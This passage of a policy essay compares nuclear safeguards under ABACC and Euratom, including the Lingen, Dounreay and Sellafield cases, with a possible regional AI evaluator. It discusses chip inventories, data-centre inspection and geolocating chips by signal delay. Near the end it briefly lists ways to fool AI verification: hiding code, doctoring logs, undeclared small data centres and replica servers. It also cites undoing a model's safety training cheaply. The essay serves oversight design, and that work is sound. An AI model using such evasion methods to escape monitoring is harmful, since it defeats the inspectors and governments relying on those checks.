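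Brazil's navy has been developing a nuclear-powered submarine for decades. The country's treaties do not forbid this, since a submarine's reactor is not a weapon. But inspectors cannot check every few weeks that the fuel is still there, because the submarine may spend months at sea, and both its location and its reactor's design are secret.

The standard IAEA agreement lets a state take nuclear fuel out of safeguards while a submarine is using it. Article 13 of the four-party agreement is stricter and requires special procedures during that time, as a working paper setting out Brazil's case at a 2022 United Nations conference explains. Nobody has tried this yet, and according to a 2016 article published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, no state without nuclear weapons had ever put a naval fuel programme under safeguards. Inspectors could presumably measure the fuel before it goes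 into the reactor and after it comes out, but deciding what they would be allowed to see in between is harder.

Other countries, including Australia, which is also acquiring nuclear-powered submarines, are likely to treat the safeguards for Brazil's submarines as a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil’s Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) warns that a new class of "nuclear submarine states" would blur the distinction between countries that have nuclear weapons and those that do not.

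Brazil asked to open talks in a letter of 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023). The talks between ABACC and the IAEA started in late May 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Brazil, IAEA in Nuclear Submarine Negotiations*, 2022). They had not produced agreed procedures when the IAEA's director general gave an update in 2024.

The submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year (Petrov (2026), *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). Brazil's domestic rules are also at an early stage, as the navy and the country's nuclear regulator set up a working group on licensing only in August 2026 (O Tempo (2026), *ANSN e Marinha criam grupo de trabalho para licenciamento de submarino nuclear*). The negotiators do not have until 2038, because Article 13 also covers prototypes and Brazil is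 building a test reactor on land.

### Would partners go easy on each other?

An inspector from a friendly country may be reluctant to find violations. Argentina and Brazil are close trading partners, and a nuclear scandal in one would embarrass both. The inspectors work in the nuclear industry and may need the goodwill of the people whose plants they visit. ABACC's leaders are also on good terms with the navy whose fuel they will have to check. In March 2024 they attended the launch of a conventional submarine at the navy's invitation, and the deputy secretary went to two more naval ceremonies that spring. These were ordinary courtesies, but they could lead a suspicious outsider to doubt ABACC's independence.

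ABACC reported no evidence of non-compliance in 2023 or 2024, but this is weak evidence that its inspections are rigorous, because a lax inspectorate would have reported the same.

Argentine inspectors have good reason to look carefully, because Argentina would have more to fear than almost any other country if Brazil built a bomb. That reason weakens as the two countries become friendlier, which is a problem because ABACC exists partly to build trust between them. Fernández Moreno also argues that ABACC's inspectors understand the plants in detail, while the IAEA sometimes sends people who do not know the technology well. That knowledge is an advantage, but inspectors who have spent their careers in the same industry may also find it easier to accept a colleague's excuse.

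The IAEA offers better protection because its inspectors visit the same plants and reach their own conclusions. They were slow to accept ABACC as a partner. Marzo recalled that it took three years to convince them that the new agency could do serious technical work. A country that trusts neither Argentina nor Brazil has little reason to rely on their assessments of each other, but it can take the IAEA's more seriously.

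Both inspectorates are less able to detect undeclared material. Argentina and Brazil have long resisted the additional protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access, and ABACC's mandate does not provide that access either. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, decided that its members should sell enrichment technology only to states with an additional protocol. It made an exception for regional arrangements like ABACC but worded it as a temporary measure. Brazil's foreign ministry called ABACC's safeguards an alternative to the protocol, while the group's chairman said that the protocol was the norm.

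The Carnegie Endowment article suggests giving ABACC the power to look for undeclared material itself. This would answer part of the objection, but it would also change the relationship, because inspectors who now check what their neighbour has declared would have to start looking for what it had left out. Some people in both countries already fear that the additional protocol would undermine the bilateral system, and in 2016 a group of Argentine academics warned that signing it without Brazil would destroy the system.

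### Why nobody has copied it

ABACC is still the only agency of its kind. In December 2014 Dunlap asked Fernández Moreno and her Brazilian counterpart, Orpet Peixoto, whether other countries could adopt the model. They said it had been possible because the two countries had compatible technical systems, had built up political and military confidence in each other, and were both willing to accept strict inspections.

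Peixoto was more hopeful and thought parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. Fernández Moreno doubted that it would become established elsewhere, because she did not expect trust to start with engineers and spread upwards in the same way. Both expected the IAEA to have too much to inspect within about 30 years, which would make regional help more welcome. Fernández Moreno still argues for such help, and in August 2026 she presented a paper in Texas on what regional systems contribute to international safeguards (ABACC, 2026).

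The obvious candidates for a similar arrangement fail at least one of the conditions. Israel has nuclear weapons and its neighbours do not, and on the Korean peninsula only the North has them. South Korea's safeguards institute has had a cooperation agreement with ABACC since 2006, but North Korea has shown no interest in anything similar. Dunlap wonders whether India and Pakistan might do better, since each has lived with the other's nuclear weapons for decades. They already exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January. But ABACC's inspectors check all the nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, and India and Pakistan would have to either reveal the size of their arsenals or exclude the material that matters most from inspection.

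Most governments that want to reassure their neighbours can choose something less demanding than mutual inspection. Dunlap counts 114 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones, compared with two in ABACC. Members of these zones promise not to have nuclear weapons but do not have to inspect each other's plants.

Other regions may find it easier to adopt parts of the model than the whole. Luers points to a method that ABACC developed for sampling uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used in enrichment. Inspectors trap the gas on small pellets, which are safer to transport than a container of the gas. ABACC first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024, and laboratories in other countries have helped test it. ABACC's training and its procedures for joint inspections could also be useful elsewhere.

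Argentina and Brazil also needed to prove that their nuclear programmes were peaceful, and at first they wanted to do so without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few other countries share this motive, because nearly every other state without nuclear weapons has already joined the treaty and accepts the IAEA's inspectors. A second inspectorate would let such a state check its neighbour with its own experts, but it would also add expense and bring more outsiders into its plants. The benefit is large only if the state distrusts both its neighbour and the IAEA, and a neighbour it distrusts that much may not agree to let its experts in.

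## How Euratom inspects its member states

The European Commission, the EU's executive, recruits Euratom's inspectors, who report to it rather than to any national government. Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, have to let in each other's experts. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands agreed to Euratom's arrangement in 1957, twelve years after a war in which Germany invaded most of the others. Lawyers call a body like the Commission "supranational" because it can give orders inside a member state without asking that state's government each time.

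### What plant operators have to do

Nine articles of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) set out the system. Article 77 requires the Commission to make sure that nuclear material is not diverted from the uses its owners have declared. Inspectors check, for example, that an operator has used uranium declared as reactor fuel for that purpose. This test differs from ABACC's because Argentina and Brazil have banned nuclear explosives, while the Euratom Treaty has no such ban.

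Most duties fall on the operator, the company or laboratory that runs a plant. The operator must tell the Commission how the plant works and keep records of its nuclear material. The Commission must also approve the methods of any plant that chemically processes used fuel, because this processing extracts plutonium. It can require operators to keep surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a store it supervises.

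The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced a regulation from 2005. An operator must describe a new plant in full at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. It normally reports changes in its stock every month, and it must keep its records for at least five years after the last material has gone. The Commission also writes rules for each larger plant, after consulting the operator and the government. These specify where to measure the material, how often to count it, and what cameras and seals to use. If a foreign company controls the plant, the local managers must meet all these obligations.

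Updating the rules took a long time. According to the European Commission (2025), a 2022 evaluation found that the old regulation had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, and the member states approved it in February 2025. Many of the new reporting forms will not apply until October 2028.

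### How inspectors get in

The Commission consults a government before an inspector's first visit to its country, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need to do their job. The government can send its own officials along, but they may not delay the inspection.

If anyone refuses to let the inspectors in, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in. Euratom has no police of its own, so it depends on the government to enforce the order.

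The European Commission does much of its checking before inspectors visit. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), written while Britain was still a member, describes how software checks operators' electronic reports for errors and contradictions. The software also does "transit matching", which compares each shipment one plant declares with the receipt another declares. If a French plant reports sending 100 kg of uranium and a German plant reports receiving 98 kg, the Commission can see both figures, while a national inspectorate might have only one. Inspectors later compare the reports with the plant's own records, and the records with the material.

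National regulators still have much to do. *Safeguards-Related Activities in Slovenia since 2000* (Češarek, 2022) reports that Slovenian officials had attended more than 82% of the international inspections in their country since 2008, including those by Euratom alone. Slovenian operators send their accounts to both Euratom and the national regulator. Češarek, who works for that regulator, also complains about bureaucracy. He finds it odd to count every gram of depleted uranium in industrial equipment when armies have left the same material on battlefields. The regulator asked the Commission in 2019 which materials the rules covered, and received a rather short reply the next year.

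### What happened at Lingen

The treaty lists four sanctions for operators that break the rules. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial aid, put the operator under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The list does not include fines, so for an operator that receives no special benefits, the next most severe sanction after a warning is outside administration.

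The Commission put a company under administration in 1990. On 8 May, workers at a fuel factory in Lingen, West Germany, took a box of uranium pellets out of a pair of transport containers. Three other boxes were still inside when somebody mistakenly left the containers beside the storage area for empty ones. Three days later, another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for the factory's American parent company and loaded these two as well. He noticed their radioactivity labels, but assumed from their location that they were empty and replaced the labels with ones for empty containers.

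An ordinary haulage company drove the uranium to Luxembourg's airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. On 15 May, staff at the parent company in Richland, Washington, found it during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of the uranium. The factory had not noticed that the uranium was missing until the Americans called, and it told the Commission the next day.

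The three boxes held about 147 kg of material, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990). But this was low-enriched uranium with no more than about 5 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's significant quantity for such material is 75 kg. Under the general rules, the factory would not even have had to give notice of such a small export. Those rules used a unit called the effective kilogram, which gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium:

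effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × (fraction of uranium-235)²

Two of the boxes held 97.15 kg at 3.95%, and the third held 49.84 kg at 2.7%:

97.15 × 0.0395² + 49.84 × 0.027² ≈ 0.19

The threshold was 1. However, the Commission's individual rules for Lingen also required notice of smaller exports.

The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything. The factory's annual stock count differed from its books by only about 0.1%. Even so, enriched uranium had left the country without the Commission's knowledge, and the factory had no back-up check that could have caught the mistake. The Commission decided a warning would be too mild and put the company under administration for four months, the maximum allowed.

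The German government had to agree on the administrators, and did so in a letter of 15 August (European Commission, *90/465/Euratom*, 1990). The administrators could read any document and instruct any manager or employee, but only on safeguards matters. Their main job was to correct the factory's internal rules and make sure people followed them.

The company appealed on 6 October, and under the treaty an appeal suspends the sanction unless the European Court of Justice orders otherwise. The company argued that it had already tightened its checks and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, but it did not object to the administrators staying. In *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the Court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators' four-month term ended. A less cooperative company could have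 kept them out for half that term. The Court's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) came more than two years after the term ended.

### Dounreay and Sellafield

The Lingen case shows little about whether Euratom's inspectors can find problems, because the Americans found that one. Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, is a better example. After a stock count there in March 1991, the inspectors warned the operator about unrecorded transfers of material. The operator modified the plant that recovered uranium from scrap, but the unrecorded transfers continued. In November another count found an unacceptably large amount of uranium unaccounted for, and the operator shut the plant.

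After workers washed out the equipment, a recount brought the figure down to a level that measurement error could explain. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) gave the operator only a warning, partly because the plant was already closed. The operator had to report on its repairs before reopening the plant, and afterwards on how well they worked.

At Sellafield, a much larger site in north-west England, inspectors found in February 2005 that nearly 30 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, according to the news site edie. That is almost four significant quantities, but measurement errors alone can add up to many kilograms in a plant that dissolves large amounts of used fuel. The European Commission issued a warning a year later, though the unaccounted-for plutonium was not the direct reason. Its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) covered only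 the site's accounting and reporting, and did not find that anyone had lost or diverted material.

The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that Sellafield had four months to fix its accounts and another six to prove that the changes worked. The company went to court in April 2006 instead, which suspended the warning. The two sides then paused the case and negotiated a programme of improvements. Commission staff met the company regularly, checked the results on site, and withdrew the warning in August 2009, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish text of the official summary. The Commission got the improvements it wanted, but the process took three and a half years instead of ten months.

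The Commission can also act against a government. It may set a deadline for the state to end an infringement and, if the state misses it, go directly to the Court of Justice. Before the 2006 warning, the Commission had ordered the British government to bring waste storage at Sellafield into line with the treaty. The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines* reported that the Commission also complained about the site's accounts and inspectors' access. According to Mahony's *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*, the energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, dismissed the British reply as having "no clear timetable" and no funding.

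The European Commission still issues warnings. In *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021*, it warned a Portuguese research centre that had not properly described its installation or kept reliable accounts.

In all these cases the operators were careless or disorganised, and the Commission did not find that any had diverted material. The sanctions have a good record of making such operators improve. They would be less useful against a government that was helping an operator to cheat, because that government would have to agree on the administrators and enforce the orders.

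### The exemption for defence

Euratom's inspectors have no rights over nuclear weapons. Article 84 of the treaty excludes from inspection material undergoing special processing for defence, and material that the armed forces store in a military establishment after such processing. It also forbids the Commission to treat civil material differently according to its intended use.

France, a founding member, was working towards a bomb when it signed the treaty and tested one in 1960. It is now the only member with nuclear weapons, and the 2025 regulation has a chapter of special rules for it. The regulation does not apply to plants or material that France has assigned to defence. Some French plants handle both civil and military material, either at different times or at once. Their operators must still describe the plants to the Commission, but if a plant handles both at once, the operator can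 leave out details for reasons of national security. Inspectors may check the civil material in both kinds of plant. France and the Commission agree on separate procedures for material that might later go to defence.

Britain had nuclear weapons long before it joined Euratom in 1973. Dounreay had physically separate military and civil installations on the same site, and Euratom's case concerned the civil part. The inspectors could therefore tell other members whether British civil material was where it should be, but they could not tell them anything about the arsenal.

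This bargain was unequal because members without nuclear weapons had all their nuclear material inspected, while France and Britain kept some of theirs from inspectors. But it may have been the only one France would accept. Argentina and Brazil chose stricter terms. Their agreement with the IAEA requires special procedures for the fuel in Brazil's planned submarine, whereas Article 84 would probably exempt such fuel from Euratom inspection altogether.

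### When Britain left

By the Brexit referendum in June 2016, Euratom had been inspecting British plants for 43 years. It also kept the central accounts for all the country's civil nuclear installations. Britain had a nuclear regulator but not a complete safeguards system of its own. On 29 March 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, gave notice that the country would leave Euratom as well as the EU.

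Sudakovova (2019), in *BREXATOM*, describes what Britain had to replace:

| What Euratom had provided | What Britain needed | Who had to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Central accounts of civil nuclear material | A new computer system, run alongside Euratom's at first | The British government |
| Inspectors | More inspectors, with training | The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the existing British regulator |
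| Membership of a three-way agreement with the IAEA | A new agreement | The British government and the IAEA |
| Nuclear cooperation agreements with other countries | New agreements with those countries | The British government and each country |
| Safeguards equipment in British plants | Ownership of the equipment | Britain, which was to reimburse the EU |

Britain originally planned to have the computer system running by the end of 2018 and to take over from Euratom in March 2019. But Euratom's arrangements continued until a transition period ended on 31 December 2020, 45 months after May gave notice. Britain needed this long even though it had an experienced regulator and decades of nuclear expertise. A small state with neither would presumably find leaving much harder.

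Leaving also brought permanent costs. As a member, Britain shared the expense of Euratom's inspectors and computers with the other member states. After leaving, it had to pay for a whole system itself, on top of the one-off costs of equipment, recruitment and negotiation. It also escaped little regulation, since the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018 required the new system to be as effective and as broad as Euratom's.

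The referendum question did not mention Euratom, and few people realised during the campaign what leaving would involve. Silke Goldberg, a lawyer whom Sudakovova cites, argues that Britain could legally have stayed, because Euratom is a separate organisation from the EU. She thinks the government left because it did not want to accept a foreign institution's authority. Other lawyers thought a country leaving the EU might have to leave Euratom too.

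Whoever was right about the law, Britain lost Euratom's nuclear inspectors because of a dispute about EU membership. A regional evaluator that belongs to a wider union runs the same risk, so its founders should let states that leave the union keep using the evaluator. Members should also keep copies of the evaluator's records and a few people who understand them. Slovenia's parallel accounts are a nuisance for its operators but would be very useful if Slovenia ever left Euratom.

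### Choosing between the two forms

| | Mutual inspection (ABACC) | Supranational inspection (Euratom) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on both states, but with no court to order access | Binding on operators and states, with court orders and sanctions |
| Speed of founding | Six years from Argentina's proposal to the agreement | Inspectors at work three years after the treaty, but with common institutions already in place |
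| Cost to sovereignty | Moderate: each state accepts its neighbour's experts and helps to run the agency | High: the Commission and the Court can overrule a government |
| Fit for distrustful neighbours | Good for two rivals with similar expertise | Good if all of them trust the common institution |

Euratom's six founders had already signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, so they had experience with a common authority before they gave one power over nuclear plants. This experience makes Euratom look like a faster model than it would be for a region without such institutions. That region would have to build them first, which could easily take longer than Argentina and Brazil took to set up ABACC.

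Even with Euratom's powers, inspectors and states could still disagree about how much access an inspection requires. For months in 2004, Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing its centrifuges, which were hidden behind panels. Had the Euratom Treaty applied, the Commission could have obtained a court ruling within three days. But the treaty entitles inspectors only to the access their task requires, so Brazil could still have argued that they did not need to look behind the panels. A court can settle such an argument quickly, but its judges would have to understand centrifuges well enough to rule on it.

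An Argentine government that suspects Brazil can rely partly on what Argentine experts have seen there, whereas a Euratom member that suspects its neighbour has to rely on the Commission's staff, who may come from anywhere in the EU. This is enough for governments that trust the Commission more than they trust each other, but it would not satisfy a government that thought its rival controlled the common institution.

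Mutual inspection also becomes unwieldy as membership grows. If every state's experts inspect every other state, n members have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to organise. Argentina and Brazil form one pair, but ASEAN's eleven members would form 55 and the EU's 27 would form 351. A supranational inspectorate can send the same staff everywhere, which helped Euratom grow from six members to 27.

Mutual inspection therefore suits two or three rivals that have comparable experts and no court they all trust. The supranational form suits a larger region whose members already obey a common authority, even when it rules against them. ASEAN fits neither well. It has too many members to inspect one another in pairs, most of them would struggle to supply expert testers, and its safety network is voluntary. It could start with a jointly staffed agency and have each member write the agency's right to test into national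 law. A developer that refused access would then face that country's courts rather than a regional one.

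## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

ABACC and Euratom are useful precedents only if inspecting AI is enough like inspecting a uranium plant. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on AI policy that draw on nuclear history and finds that they often discuss the IAEA as a model.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

The IAEA appeals to these writers partly because it both inspects countries and helps them use nuclear technology. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, uses this combination as a reference for AI. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), writing as an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, calls for an international body that would do roughly for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear technology.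 He expects that restricting access to models alone would push people to use them without oversight. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would work up to trial inspections of data centres. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) treats audits of software repositories as the AI equivalent of IAEA inspections, and logs of access and use as the equivalent of materials accounting.

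Critics object to this kind of matching. A uranium ledger is useful because an inspector can check it by weighing the uranium. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the IAEA's strength rests on such measurements, and that an "IAEA for AI" without an equivalent would copy the institution but lack what makes it effective. An inspector can weigh uranium without being as skilled as the plant's engineers, but an AI evaluator may have to judge a model that is better than the evaluator at the task being tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that experts can check arms control measurements against objective standards, but that there is no comparable method for detecting harm from AI in advance.

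The critics are right about the scales, but they overstate the contrast. Rost adds that tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, but the IAEA cannot rule out a secret enrichment plant either. The difference is that nuclear inspectors can check declared material very well, even if they struggle to find undeclared material, while AI evaluators have trouble even with the models that developers hand over.

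Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that finding out a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful lesson, and that nuclear history gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry. This is a fair defence of the research, but someone designing an evaluator also needs to know which parts of nuclear inspection to copy.

### Five differences

The nuclear material balance has no equivalent in AI, because you can't weigh a model's abilities and add them up like kilograms of uranium. But neighbouring countries can still agree on how to measure those abilities, as Argentina and Brazil agreed on how to count nuclear material before they checked each other's figures. If two teams use the same tasks, tools, computing budget and scoring rules, they can learn something from a disagreement between their results.

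**A model can be in many places at once.** Someone can copy a model's weights without disturbing the original, so an intact seal on the server is little evidence that the model hasn't been copied. Inspectors who find every declared copy still can't conclude that there are no others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the largest models run to terabytes, which may make copying them slightly easier to detect. Copies are also cheap to alter. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 US cents.

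Stocktaking is therefore of little use for models, but checking a model's identity is still useful. An evaluator can calculate a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one of the weights, and use it to confirm that two teams tested the same model. Because models can be copied, every member of a regional evaluator could test an identical one at the same time if its owner agreed, whereas laboratories must divide up a uranium sample.

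**AI models change within months.** Nuclear inspection rules could develop slowly because the properties of plutonium don't change. The IAEA went about thirteen years without a standard inspection agreement, by Belfield's count, and Euratom kept one set of detailed rules for twenty years. By contrast, the computation used to train the most advanced AI models grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to Ansari.

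An AI evaluator therefore cannot spend years perfecting a procedure for each model. It can borrow from ABACC's design visits, in which inspectors look for changes to a plant. Rost describes a version of this in American medicine, where the manufacturer of an AI medical device can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it may make and which will trigger a new review. A regional evaluator could ask for a similar list and retest a model after any update the list doesn't allow. It would still need a way to detect unreported updates.

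**For most states, the owners of advanced AI are foreign companies.** Argentina's government could open its nuclear plants to Brazilian inspectors and get access to Brazil's in return. Most states have nothing similar to offer an AI developer. Thailand cannot get access to GPT-6 by offering OpenAI an inspection of a Thai laboratory, because OpenAI has no reason to want one. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%.

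Companies may also fight inspection. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. Reciprocity between states will not overcome this resistance. Euratom's practice of placing duties directly on operators may be more useful, at least for companies that run data centres or sell AI systems inside the region.

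**AI has no agreed danger threshold.** The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as cause for concern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international rules on AI. Four would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, but their limits span a thousandfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The other four set no figure.

Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit. A regional evaluator therefore cannot set itself a target like the IAEA's. It can still decide before a test how large a discrepancy it will investigate, as nuclear inspectors do with missing uranium. Suppose two teams each give a model 400 tasks, drawn separately at random from the same large collection, and it passes about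 60%. The standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A gap of up to about 7 points could easily be due to chance. A larger gap should lead to a rerun before either government accuses the other of cheating.

### Counting chips and data centres

Training and running advanced models takes many specialised chips. These are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material, because they are physical objects with serial numbers and can be counted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI hardware. In general, the methods a treaty would need most are the least ready. Inspection is ready for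 use, and a register that tracks each chip from factory to scrapyard needs only engineering work, but meters inside the chips that would count their calculations still need research.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to inspect a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald wrote it for the US agency that enforces export controls, but a regional evaluator could follow the same steps. The company sends an inventory and a floor plan before the visit. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and confirm that the equipment works.

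This last step matters. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Nuclear inspectors also have to watch for dummy fuel assemblies.

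Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checks that don't need a visit. The inspectorate could pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby office. This should not be much of a burden, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, the operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

Another method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and no signal can travel faster than light:

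greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from it. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok, so a region of small states would need several servers and much faster answers to tell which country a chip was in. Someone who extracted the chip's key or took control of one of the servers could fake the result.

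Counting chips shows how much computation a data centre could do:

computation = chips × operations per second × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 1,000 of them would pass the strictest limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison after 29 days and reach the loosest after 79 years.

Counting chips does not show what they were used for. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would record the data passing between chips, which inspectors could compare with what the operator declared. These devices still need development. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection are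 much closer to being ready, though it is hard to know how well they would work against a determined government.

Hidden chips are the weakest point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and many of the rest could probably be traced with more work. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. One with 1,000 may have the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the size of the 10,000-chip site, but missed all four smaller ones.

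This is a problem for a regional evaluator, because many of the data centres its members care about will be small. For example, 1,000 chips could break the strictest limit in a month but would be hard to find from space. Inspectors could ask electricity companies for their records, but a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, so it may not stand out.

### Two different jobs

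A regional evaluator could test models from abroad for all its members, and it could help the members check one another. Comparisons with nuclear inspection tend to treat these two jobs as one, although they need different arrangements.

Neighbouring countries mostly have the same interests in evaluating imported models. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Khmer, Cambodia has little reason to hide that from Thailand, since the developer has more to lose from disclosure. Members need a common laboratory with good staff, agreed procedures and enough computing power. Sending Thai experts to watch Cambodian ones would add little. Both countries would still want a say in which languages are tested first. A member that hosts the developer's offices or hopes for its investment might prefer a gentle report, so no single member should decide what the laboratory publishes.

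Checking one another is much closer to what ABACC does, since each government may have something to hide and something it wants to see. It could cover at least four things:

| What neighbours check | What they could establish | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Whether the declared chips are present and working | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones computed |
| Government uses of AI | Whether a ministry is using the version that evaluators tested | Systems that the state keeps out of the inspection |
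| Locally trained models | What one version can do in agreed tests | Other versions, or work under another organisation's name |
| A neighbour's test results | Whether a second team gets similar scores | A poor test that both teams used |

Some of these gaps would be easy to exploit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ways to fool inspectors, such as hiding code, doctoring a data centre's logs, and finishing a model at an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Governments will probably also insist on excluding military systems, as France did with Euratom. Neighbouring states might then learn nothing about each other's military drones, even if they learn a lot about civilian systems such as tax-office chatbots.

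Scher and Thiergart describe what one state would need to trust a test of another's model. It must know that the right model is being tested, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure something useful. A "trusted execution environment", a protected area inside a chip, could help with the first two, but it can't make a bad test useful. It would run only code that both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

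A compromise like the one over Brazil's centrifuges at Resende should work for AI, but it may require more trust. Hatz describes research by Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. More complex technologies required closer cooperation and carried a greater risk of revealing sensitive information. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to start with chips, which they can count without looking at anyone's code.

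Pooled staff and shared methods are useful both for evaluating imported products and for checking whether governments are cheating, and the same people could do some of each. But the two jobs should have different rules. Applying military secrecy to every imported chatbot would make a laboratory too slow to help a hospital choose one. Checks on a government suspected of cheating need stricter rules, because goodwill between colleagues would not convince the neighbour that suspects it.

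### What happens when ABACC's design moves to mining

Evidence from outside AI can help show how widely ABACC's design applies. *Hacia una autonomía estratégica regional* (Bachelin Sena, 2026), published by the Argentine Council for International Relations, examines whether Argentina and Brazil could use the design for critical minerals such as lithium and niobium. It identifies four principles behind ABACC: protection from political swings, continuity among technical staff, equal verification on both sides, and a shared vital interest.

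Bachelin Sena thinks the first three can be adapted. A minerals agency could give six to eight senior experts staggered five-year terms that don't follow either country's elections. Shared certificates showing where minerals came from could replace the accounts of nuclear material. The shared interest is harder to adapt. ABACC's inspections continued because neither government could accept an unrestrained arms race. In mining, both countries want profits and foreign investment, and either can make a separate deal with China. The agency would survive only if it produced benefits early, for instance through a certificate that reduced mining companies' cost of complying with buyers' rules.

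CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2026), from a Brazilian think tank, makes much the same argument, sometimes in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. It is more cautious about timing. Bachelin Sena's first recommendation is to set up the new body, which would then take on its work in stages. The CEBRI article proposes starting with working groups and considering a permanent body only after pilot projects have produced results, such as a major buyer accepting the shared certificate. There is some reason for this caution, because even friendly projects between the two countries run late. Their joint ocean-monitoring satellite, for example, is now due in 2027, more than five years behind schedule.

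Neither article reports an experiment, and the minerals agency does not exist, but the reasoning fits AI fairly well. Whether they were testing imported models or certifying minerals, members would benefit from cooperating but could leave without serious harm. The evaluator would therefore have to be useful quickly. If no health ministry has used one of its results within the first year or two, finance ministries will start to question its funding.

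Mutual inspection would have a firmer basis if neighbours feared each other's AI as much as Argentina and Brazil feared a nuclear arms race. So far, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several of the works Hatz reviewed contrast this disagreement with the reaction to Hiroshima, after which there was little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do. A region could therefore reasonably open a common laboratory first and leave mutual inspection until later.

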